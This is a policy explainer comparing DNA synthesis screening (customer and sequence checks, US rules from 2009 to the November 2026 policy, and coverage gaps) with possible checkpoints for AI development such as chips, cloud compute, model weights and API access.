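# Screening Points in the AI Supply Chain Compared with DNA Synthesis Screening

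## How a DNA order is screened, and where AI development could be checked

Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before a company makes or ships the material. It aims to keep the genetic material of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins from people who have no good reason to have it. AI policy researchers have proposed similar checks on what AI developers or users need: specialised chips, rented computing time, the file containing a finished model, or access to a model over the internet. Both kinds of screening depend on finding a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that nearly everyone must pass through and few sellers control. The two supply chains also overlap in practice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, identifies safeguards on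 AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points on the path to a biological weapon made with AI's help.

### Made-to-order DNA

DNA is a long chain built from four chemical units called bases, and their order is its sequence. Biologists once had to get a gene from an organism that carried it. Today a researcher can paste a sequence into the website of a company, called a provider, which builds the molecule chemically and mails it. Short pieces arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research body that ran workshops with the industry. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Vaccines, diagnostic tests, medicines, crops and industrial biotechnology depend on this trade,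 according to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). Some laboratories also own a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the premises.

The DNA synthesis trade became a place for checks because viral genomes are short enough to build from synthetic DNA. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19, has about 30,000 bases, while the human genome has roughly 100,000 times as many. In 2002 microbiologists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. The work cost $300,000 at the time. The same genetic material would now cost under $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel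 Bio for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

Keeping a pathogen away from people once mostly meant guarding the places that held samples of it. Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that natural smallpox survives at two secure sites, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. Such a fragment is generally harmless by itself, but the episode drew considerable attention to what providers were willing to ship. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes two lasting results in the years that followed. Five large providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first guidance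 in 2010. The checks are a precaution, as IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a weapon.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university laboratory wants the gene for a fluorescent protein, which biologists put into cells to make them glow under a microscope. The laboratory already has an account with a DNA provider, which confirmed the laboratory's email address or phone number at sign-up. To place the order, the laboratory gives a name, an institution, a postal address, a phone number and an email address, which is the minimum information EBRC recommends collecting. The provider also asks whether the order contains a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

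Checking the buyer is called customer screening, or know-your-customer (KYC). Providers should confirm the buyer's identity on every order. Large providers receive too many orders to do this by hand, so they use software, for example to match the delivery address to the institution. Providers check legitimacy, meaning whether the buyer has a sound reason to want the material, only when an order contains a sequence of concern.

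Software then examines the sequence, and EBRC's 2022 paper describes two common methods. With a block list, the provider compares the order only with a list of known dangerous sequences and flags anything that aligns closely. This produces many false alarms, because harmless organisms often share much of their DNA with dangerous relatives. The best match method uses a large reference database of sequences of every kind. The software takes each span of 200 base pairs (a base pair is one rung of the double-stranded molecule), together with the six protein sequences that the span could encode, and looks for the closest known relative. It raises a flag only if that relative is unique to a pathogen or toxin on an official control list. The IGSC's original protocol used both kinds of reference, requiring members to compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens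 and with at least one public databank, according to the gene company ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

The closest match to the fluorescent protein gene is a jellyfish gene or something similar, so the order passes. The company makes the DNA and ships it, quite possibly without any employee looking at the sequence.

Suppose the same laboratory also orders several fragments of the gene for the outer protein of Ebola virus, which a vaccine researcher might well need. HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) describes a nearly identical case. The software flags the fragments, and the order stays pending while staff ask the customer for evidence of legitimate use. Some documents are enough on their own, such as proof that the institution has approved the project or that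 the recipient has registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, the US scheme for laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The provider can also accept weaker evidence in combination, such as a publication history with a research plan, or an affiliation with the name of a biosafety officer. A foreign customer may also need an export licence. The provider ships the order once it is satisfied.

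Much of this depends on judgement. In another of HHS's invented cases, an amateur biologist with no institutional affiliation orders hundreds of short pieces of DNA to her home. No single piece is a sequence of concern, but the provider checks them together and finds that some would form part of plum pox virus, which causes a disease of fruit trees. She says she is testing DNA as a way to store data and did not know about the match. The provider offers to send everything except the matching pieces. After she supplies her research plan, several journal articles and a newspaper cutting about a student biology competition, the provider ships the whole order, though another reviewer could reasonably have wanted more evidence.

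EBRC advises providers to refuse an order if the customer cannot show a legitimate purpose, and HHS has suggested that they also report it to the FBI. In April 2024, however, no US law required providers to act on a worrying order (*Gene Synthesis Security*, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, 2024).

Whatever the outcome, the provider keeps records. HHS recommends at least three years and preferably eight. The file should contain the customer's details, the sequence, the dates and delivery address, every match the software found (including those that staff judged acceptable) and the reasons for the final decision. The fluorescent protein order leaves a record too, which is useful if an investigator later wants to know everything a particular customer bought. A new US policy of 5 November 2026 makes eight years the minimum for sellers that supply federally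 funded life scientists, and applies screening to orders of 50 nucleotides (single bases) or more, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Comparing sequences costs little, and free tools exist, but human reviewers are expensive. IFP cites a study in which checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. On a $70 order, the human check would cost a fifth of the price.

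Deciding which sequences belong on the list is harder, and there is no agreement beyond the sequences of certain known pathogens. Many sequences unique to a regulated organism are harmless, since a virus or bacterium needs ordinary genes to live, while some hazardous sequences come from organisms that no government regulates. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and hopes regulators will adopt the result.

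Coverage is the share of sellers, or of orders, in a market that screening reaches. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that coverage is uneven around the world. Effectiveness is the chance that a screened order is stopped when it should be. Self-attestation is a seller's own declaration that it follows the rules, with no outside check. In red-teaming, authorised testers try to make the control fail. Strategic ambiguity means keeping would-be attackers unsure which sellers screen.

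### Four points in the AI supply chain

In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data and adjust an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Running the finished model for users also takes chips. This processing power is called compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the technical inputs as compute, data and algorithms, all of which depend on human talent. Data and algorithms are hard to control once published, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. That leaves four points at which somebody sells or grants something and could, in principle, check the recipient first.

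**Chips** are physical goods. NVIDIA designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. The Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing in 2020, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A seller of chips knows the customer's name, the delivery address, the number of chips and their specifications, such as operations per second and memory bandwidth. US export controls use a single measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance (TPP). The seller cannot tell from the order form what the buyer will compute, and a chip may change hands before anyone switches it on.

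**Cloud compute.** Most people who want to use AI chips rent them from a cloud company, and a few large firms dominate that business. Customers use the chips over a network, but the company keeps the hardware, so it can cut a customer off. It also holds the customer's account and payment details and can measure how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much power they draw. It is harder to learn which model is running on the chips. Data centre owners would have to monitor their customers' work and separate AI from everything else on the same machines, which Sastry and colleagues warn would raise privacy concerns.

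**Model weights.** The developer provides a copy of a digital file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Other developers keep their weights private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or could license them to selected partners. A developer that releases weights can set terms and may know who downloaded the file from its own site, but it cannot see what happens on the recipient's computers or track further copies. Weights can also be stolen, in which case there is no order to examine.

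**API access.** The developer can instead keep the weights on servers it controls and sell use of the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every request arrives with its full content and an account attached, so the developer can inspect it, refuse it or close the account. The developer does not see what the customer does with the answers afterwards, which may include training another model on them (distillation).

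### Five questions for a supply point

A step in a supply chain needs more than a seller to be a good place for a check. Supermarkets, for example, sell kitchen knives without running background checks on buyers. The following questions help identify the promising points.

1. Is the input hard to do without?
2. Are the sellers few?
3. Does the order show what it is for?
4. Can the seller identify the buyer?
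5. Can anyone track or withdraw the goods afterwards?

Most of the list comes from biosecurity. The IFP essay describes several months of work with research partners to assess more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. None looked as promising as synthetic DNA, because engineering a pandemic pathogen almost always requires synthetic DNA, the order carries unusually clear information about intent, and relatively few companies can make gene-length DNA well. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so it has a stake in that conclusion, but each reason can be checked separately. The question about identifying the buyer comes from the same essay, which notes that every DNA order contains both a sequence and a customer. It adds that customer screening could in theory accompany the sale of any product, whereas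 sequence screening is unique to synthetic DNA.

The question about tracking and withdrawal draws more on Sastry and colleagues, who name four properties that make compute attractive to policymakers. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws as much power as a town, and only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. It is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their speed measured. Its supply chain is also concentrated. They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

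| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements by Sastry and colleagues, who concede that some of the underlying facts could change. Data centres can be hidden underground or inside other industrial sites, and training would be harder to detect if it were spread across many smaller sites.

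The two lists overlap on concentration and on the importance of the input. Sastry and colleagues treat importance separately from the four properties, arguing that general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. The lists differ in what an order reveals about its purpose. A DNA sequence describes the thing ordered. The nearest equivalent for compute is quantity, and a count of chips indicates how large a model the buyer could train but not what the model would be for. Quantity can stand in for danger only to the extent that dangerous models are also large, and Sastry and colleagues caution that small, specialised models could pose major risks.

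Advocates of controlling the inputs to AI development argue that rules on how people use models would miss some of the worst cases. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little compute, copies are easy to move, and thieves and hostile states do not register their use with a regulator. Governments therefore need some control earlier, they argue, while the model is still in development. DNA synthesis screening also acts early, on the material before anyone has used it.

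### The questions put to DNA

Synthetic DNA is hard to do without because nearly every engineering route uses it. IFP contrasts it with inputs that matter only for some threats or have easy substitutes. An attacker who cannot get a special strain of laboratory mouse can choose a pathogen that does not require one, and hobbyists already mix their own growth medium for bacteria, using bodybuilding supplements for the protein. But there are serious exceptions. Someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it without building a genome, and IFP ranks live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint. A sophisticated group or a government could make its own DNA, which is why the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology expect screening to work best against accidents and unskilled attackers.

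Providers have concentrated on screening gene-length orders, but methods of joining shorter pieces of DNA have improved. Screening gene-length orders is therefore no longer enough on its own, according to Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian of Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (November 2026), which appeared five months after the IFP essay.

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. China has 33 per cent of them, the United States 25 per cent and the European Union 11 per cent. These are shares of companies, not of DNA sold. The industry has far fewer companies than supply pipettes, but far more than the one that makes the most advanced lithography machines. The concentration that matters for DNA is geographical, because a handful of legislatures could regulate most of the industry, provided that China's were among them. Short pieces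 of DNA have up to five times as many manufacturers as gene-length DNA.

A DNA order reveals more about its intended use than an order for almost any other laboratory supply. A box of pipettes looks the same whoever buys it, while a DNA sequence can show whether the customer wants a fluorescent protein or part of smallpox. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker might order the same Ebola fragment, so the sequence doesn't reveal the customer's motive. EBRC adds that some sequences would be worrying only in a particular biological setting, and that laboratories routinely order them for good reasons. Providers therefore need to investigate the customer when an order is flagged. Otherwise, they would have to refuse a good deal of legitimate research or let everything through.

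Providers can usually identify the buyer, but research groups often share one account among many users. Many providers also sell through distributors, in which case the company that makes the DNA may never learn who will use it. To address this, the IGSC's revised protocol, as described by SynBioBeta, requires members to supply regulated-pathogen sequences only to verified laboratories in government, universities and industry, and never to resellers. IGSC membership is voluntary, however, and a customer refused by a member can try a company that hasn't joined.

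Tracking and withdrawal are the weakest points for DNA. A provider cannot recall a tube from a customer's freezer, and the customer can copy the contents with ordinary laboratory methods. The provider has only the record of the sale. HHS asks recipients to log any transfer of a sequence of concern to a colleague and to confirm that the colleague has a legitimate use for it, but this depends on the recipient's good faith. Without records, an investigator would struggle to connect misused DNA with the company that made it, and IFP lists this as one reason some companies see little to gain from screening.

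## US rules for DNA sellers, from voluntary guidance to conditions on federal money

No US statute requires companies to screen the DNA they sell. Shipping certain sequences to an unauthorised customer can violate Federal Select Agent Program rules or export controls, but each company decides how to avoid doing so. Over two decades, the federal government has gone from advising companies to screen to restricting which companies the scientists it funds may buy from. Under its newest policy, of November 2026, a federal agency will also test whether the screening works.

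| Step | Whom it addresses | Force | Who checks the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol, 2009 | Member companies | Voluntary commitment | No government body |
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Sellers of double-stranded DNA | Advice | No government body |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Sellers, resellers, users and makers of benchtop machines | Advice | No government body |
| White House framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers | Condition of funding | The seller itself |
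| National policy, 2026 | Federally funded buyers | Condition of funding, with penalties | Federal agencies |
| Senate bill S. 3741 (not passed) | All providers selling to US customers | Law | Auditors and authorised testers |

### Companies write the first rules

When a *Guardian* reporter ordered smallpox DNA in June 2006, no rule required the seller to check the sequence. The fragment had 78 base pairs, from a genome of about 185,000, and the reporter had asked scientists how to make it as harmless as possible. The newspaper found that many companies screened their orders only sometimes or not at all, according to Epstein and colleagues. Blue Heron Biotech was one of the first to screen, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it had agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens.

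The companies also worried about a law of December 2004 that made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included vaccinia, the related virus used as the smallpox vaccine, and manufacturers feared that an ordinary order could involve them in a felony. In the summer of 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for better-drafted rules before anything went wrong. They worked out with the FBI how a company could report a suspicious order, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

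A separate group of German firms drafted a code of conduct in which human experts would examine worrying matches. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper alternative that would automatically compare orders with a prepared list, without human analysis. Critics considered it weaker than what many firms were already doing, and the two companies dropped it by September. That November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the IGSC, whose protocol required a human expert to review every hit. The member company then had to accept the order, investigate the customer further or reject the order. Members also agreed to keep records for eight years.

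### Federal advice

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended mandatory common screening standards and a rule that researchers could spend federal money only with compliant sellers. Officials from several agencies considered the report in 2007 and chose voluntary guidance, which was easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator. HHS published the guidance in October 2010. It was the first screening guidance from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

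In its 2010 guidance, HHS asked sellers of double-stranded DNA to verify every customer, look out for warning signs and detect sequences of concern as short as 200 base pairs, even within longer orders. Commenters on the draft had wanted HHS to include the short single strands called oligonucleotides and to supply a government database of dangerous sequences. HHS declined to include oligonucleotides because it considered them a harder route to a pathogen and harder for their makers to screen. It declined to supply a database because there was not yet an objective way to tell which sequences from unregulated organisms were dangerous. Instead, it asked sellers to use the existing lists of select agents and export-controlled pathogens, which avoided restricting the DNA of microbes that were not themselves restricted.

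Some companies were relieved to finally have a standard, while others thought it was lower than the one the industry had already adopted. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that compliance was widespread even though it was voluntary. The institute also noted that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of US customers for double-stranded DNA, so a rule limiting which companies they could buy from would give sellers a strong reason to screen. The White House issued such a rule in 2024.

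HHS first tried to revise the guidance in 2018, but that attempt lapsed. It started again in August 2020 and published the new version in October 2023. Companies and researchers told HHS that without a federal list, sellers had applied the guidance inconsistently. They also complained that expert review made up a growing share of the price of an order as synthesis got cheaper.

The voluntary 2023 guidance reduced the length to screen from 200 nucleotides to 50 and added RNA and single-stranded DNA. It extended sequences of concern to those that contribute to disease or toxicity in any organism, regulated or not. HHS admitted that the database needed for this wider definition might not exist yet, and encouraged industry to develop one. The guidance also covered many more people. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page by ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, users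 and resellers should verify anyone receiving a sequence of concern, and makers of benchtop synthesizers should ensure that their machines identify such sequences before making them.

Two states tried to go further. A 2022 California law requires the California State University system to write purchasing rules favouring providers with safeguards. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required the state to certify providers and fined uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, objected that the federal government should regulate this and that state laws would create a patchwork. The sponsors withdrew the bill before a floor vote.

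### The 2024 framework and its short life

The first federal requirement came from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and told agencies to make following it a condition of research grants. OSTP published the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from companies that followed the framework.

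*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages of screening. In the first, sellers would compare stretches of 200 nucleotides with the federal lists and verify customers whose orders were flagged. The second, planned for 13 October 2026, would shorten the stretches to 50 nucleotides and extend screening to harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. The framework also required sellers to report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years.

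Sellers themselves attested that they followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025) suggests that buyers check a company's website for a statement that it does so. Sellers could choose commercial, open-source or home-made screening software. According to the center, they were to apply standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where these were available. Biden's order had instructed NIST to write specifications for good screening and methods of assessing compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Epstein and colleagues found that neither agency had delivered them by January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order. A careless company could therefore post much the same statement as a careful one, and researchers had no official test results to distinguish them.

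On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* carried a notice of the coming revision but no guidance for buyers in the meantime. The order called for stronger enforcement and aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 per cent of the work on human pathogens in the United States. The 90 days ran out in August 2025, and the replacement came 15 months later, after the planned date for the framework's second stage had also passed.

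*Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a set of recommendations from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned of "policy whiplash" between administrations. A company has less reason to pay for a screening system if the next president may drop the rule that made it worthwhile. ARI concluded that Congress should put the requirement into law.

### The 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Like the framework, it places requirements on buyers. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. HHS, with the Department of Agriculture, will maintain a public list of these suppliers, according to *National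 Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. Laboratories will check that list instead of looking for a statement on the seller's website, as they did before.

To qualify, a supplier must do four things:

- submit every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
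- keep its screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years.

Here, "screener" means the service or system that examines the sequence. The manufacturer, the provider and any reseller may divide these duties, as long as together they meet all of them.

NIST will do most of the new work. It will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm that decides what belongs on it. The list would settle one of the oldest complaints about the guidance, since companies asked HHS for a federal database in 2010 and again in 2020. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, according to NTI's account of the policy.

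The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to report suspicious orders. Now the verified screener will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will report any concern it cannot resolve. NIST is to set common procedures and deadlines. A supplier reluctant to report a good customer will therefore no longer be the only one able to. Epstein and colleagues describe this reluctance as a persistent difficulty, because customers expect suppliers to keep their designs confidential.

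The 2024 framework regulated the sale of benchtop machines but did little about what owners made with them afterwards. The new policy is stricter and requires a machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed only under conditions that NIST has verified.

Penalties fall on the recipients of federal money. The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy, and suppliers mainly risk losing them as customers.

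The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. The policy replaces the 2024 framework now and will replace the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance once agencies have fully implemented the policy.

Outside verification should also make competition fairer. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with companies that skip safeguards. Under self-attestation, companies that skipped safeguards could keep their lower costs and still claim to comply. Now a company that wants to sell to federally funded scientists will need a verified screener. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. How much progress it brings will depend on tests that NIST has not yet designed.

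### What the policy leaves out

The policy's largest omission is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although the 2025 order was meant to reach research outside the federal system. Agencies are supposed to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI could find no mechanism for doing so. A company with both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone, because running two systems is inconvenient. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supports the policy, hopes this will happen. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to take on the cost of screening.

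Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has pointed to the benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories. The requirement to refuse unauthorised jobs applies to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, so one bought before the rules could remain in use for years.

NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that Endy doubts the money will arrive in time for all the work NIST has to do. NIST's record is not encouraging, since it had not delivered the specifications the 2023 order called for when that order was revoked. The new policy depends on NIST much more than the old framework did, because a seller could attest that it followed the framework without any NIST standard but cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one.

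A later administration can also revise NSTM-6 without asking Congress. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is sensible for a fast-moving technology. But the 2024 framework's status became uncertain within days of its start date because it depended on executive authority, as NSTM-6 does.

### Bills that would cover the whole market

Three bills in Congress bear on these gaps. The broadest Senate proposal is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. It would apply to every provider selling to US customers, whoever funds the research, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects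 American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That would include foreign companies that sell to American customers, who buy roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. The bill would also set up audits and adversarial tests, and order a review of all federal biosecurity powers to find overlaps and gaps.

Members of both parties introduced H.R. 10197, the House counterpart, on 31 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists the bill as being with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, so it would rely on Congress's power over trade rather than on research grants.

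Neither bill had passed when NTI reviewed them on 12 November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into a single bill that covers every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer. Under that bill, the Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would have legal authority to test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them.

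A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has got further. It crossed from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would direct NIST to carry out measurement research on screening tools and standards. This would give part of NIST's work a basis in law but would not require any company to screen. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced screening bills.

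Federal interest in screening has grown. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. Their count includes letters, reports and bills that never became law, so it is a better measure of attention than of regulation.

### The open letter and the case against a mandate

On 3 June 2026 a large group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter, organised by the think tanks IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), asking Congress to make screening mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, national security specialists from both parties and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.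 The AI executives were asking for a rule on other companies' products, which costs them little. The DNA companies' signatures are more informative because they would bear the cost. Many of the largest already screen voluntarily, though, and a mandate would impose the same expense on their cheaper competitors.

The letter, reprinted in full in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), calls for record-keeping as well as screening. Records would let investigators trace a dangerous order to its source if it got past screening, and the signatories think the prospect of being traced would deter some people from trying. They want Congress to create a single national standard during the current session. They also encourage states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid the patchwork that worried the Maryland trade group.

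Sceptics of the 2010 guidance argued that DNA is not the main obstacle for a would-be attacker. Making a pathogen takes practical laboratory skill that nobody can simply write down, so they thought cheaper DNA added less danger than people supposed. The letter responds that AI may weaken this barrier, since AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialities. It concedes that the evidence on present-day risk is mixed, but maintains that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, because governments recognised the danger long before current models existed.

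Other objections are about how a mandate would work. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour one, warn that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a badly designed law could protect incumbents. They suggest public NIST standards and a bigger market in outside screening services, so that small providers would not need to build their own systems. But a law that required outside screening before enough services existed could itself shrink the market. They also caution that without reliable tests of what screening tools detect, a mandate could create paperwork with little security value. This is a reason to develop the tests first, or at least to fund NIST to develop them alongside the law.

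Another weakness of rules built around fixed lists is that AI tools can help design sequences that no list contains. NTI proposes a review every two years to give a binding law some of the flexibility that officials valued in voluntary guidance, though the last revision of that guidance took more than three years from the first request for comments.

Gronvall argued in 2010 that the government should resist calls for stricter oversight than the voluntary guidance, partly because a database of dangerous sequences would be expensive and would lag behind the science. She supported the Maryland bill in 2021 and now considers screening necessary, but as one measure among many. She told *Science* that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as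 a deliberate one.

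## How many DNA sellers screen, and what partial coverage achieves

Nobody has counted how many DNA sellers screen. EBRC wrote in 2022 that the true percentages of screened and unscreened DNA were unknown, and the most quoted figure comes from the industry itself. The US policy of November 2026 does not cover sellers with only private customers, so for now the market will still include some sellers that don't screen. The effect of screening then depends on how easily a would-be attacker can find one of them.

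### Share of orders and share of companies

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that experts estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The paper does not explain how they arrived at that figure, but an older claim would also leave about 20 per cent of capacity outside the IGSC. The five companies that founded the consortium in November 2009 said they represented about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's announcement. The consortium now has 36 members, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* again puts their share at about 80 per cent of the global market.

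IGSC members' share of the market is unlikely to have stayed at 80 per cent while the membership grew sevenfold. RAND notes that the claim is widely used but remains unverified. RAND also cites a market analysis in which five large companies, all IGSC members, earn 45 to 50 per cent of global gene synthesis revenue. The other 31 members would need to earn about 30 per cent to bring the total to 80. That is possible, but showing it would require sales data.

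Only a small share of DNA synthesis companies are known to screen. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops screening tools and standards, has mapped about 1,000 of these companies in 81 countries. According to RAND, 69 of them are known to screen and 16 are known not to, while the practices of the other 900 or so are largely unknown. Many companies on the map probably sell only short pieces of DNA, since only about 200 worldwide make gene-length DNA. Even if all 69 known screeners were among those 200, they would make up only about a third of the group.

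Researchers have struggled to find out what the rest do. *Screening State of Play*, a 2024 interview study, contacted 56 providers and other organisations in the field. Fifteen declined an interview, 13 never replied, and only 18 gave full answers. Of those 18, 14 were IGSC members and one was the IGSC itself. Companies that have already promised to screen are the most willing to talk about it, so the study reveals little about everyone else.

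The share of orders screened is the right measure for a customer who isn't trying to avoid screening. An inexperienced laboratory that orders something hazardous by mistake will probably use a popular seller, and popular sellers mostly screen. But an attacker can choose a seller in order to avoid screening. Suppose one company handles 80 per cent of all orders and screens every one, while 199 small companies share the rest and screen nothing. Only half a per cent of companies would screen, so an attacker who picked one at random would almost certainly avoid screening.

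Real markets are less extreme, but the share of companies and the share of the market still differ. The United States has a quarter of the companies that make gene-length DNA but, according to Hovde and colleagues, 55 per cent of the DNA synthesis market. In their essay for IFP, Sentinel Bio's staff set a target for more than 80 per cent of *companies* to screen by 2030. The IGSC's claim to 80 per cent of the *market* does not mean that the industry has already met that target.

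### Why a seller might not bother

Sellers see little risk to themselves because there is no known case of a weapon built from synthetic DNA, and investigators would be unlikely to trace one to its supplier. A seller that screens also pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of a slightly lower risk of a pandemic. Economists call such a benefit to others a positive externality, and companies usually do too little of what produces one.

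Competition makes the problem worse. A company that skips screening can charge less and, often more importantly, deliver sooner. Flagged orders have to wait for a human reviewer, and laboratories working to a deadline may go elsewhere. Most of the providers that RAND interviewed favoured a legal requirement to screen because they said they could not compete with companies that don't screen or that ignore the results. Others, particularly those with many customers, had noticed no loss of business. RAND does not claim that its interviews represent the industry, so they are weak evidence of how widespread the problem is.

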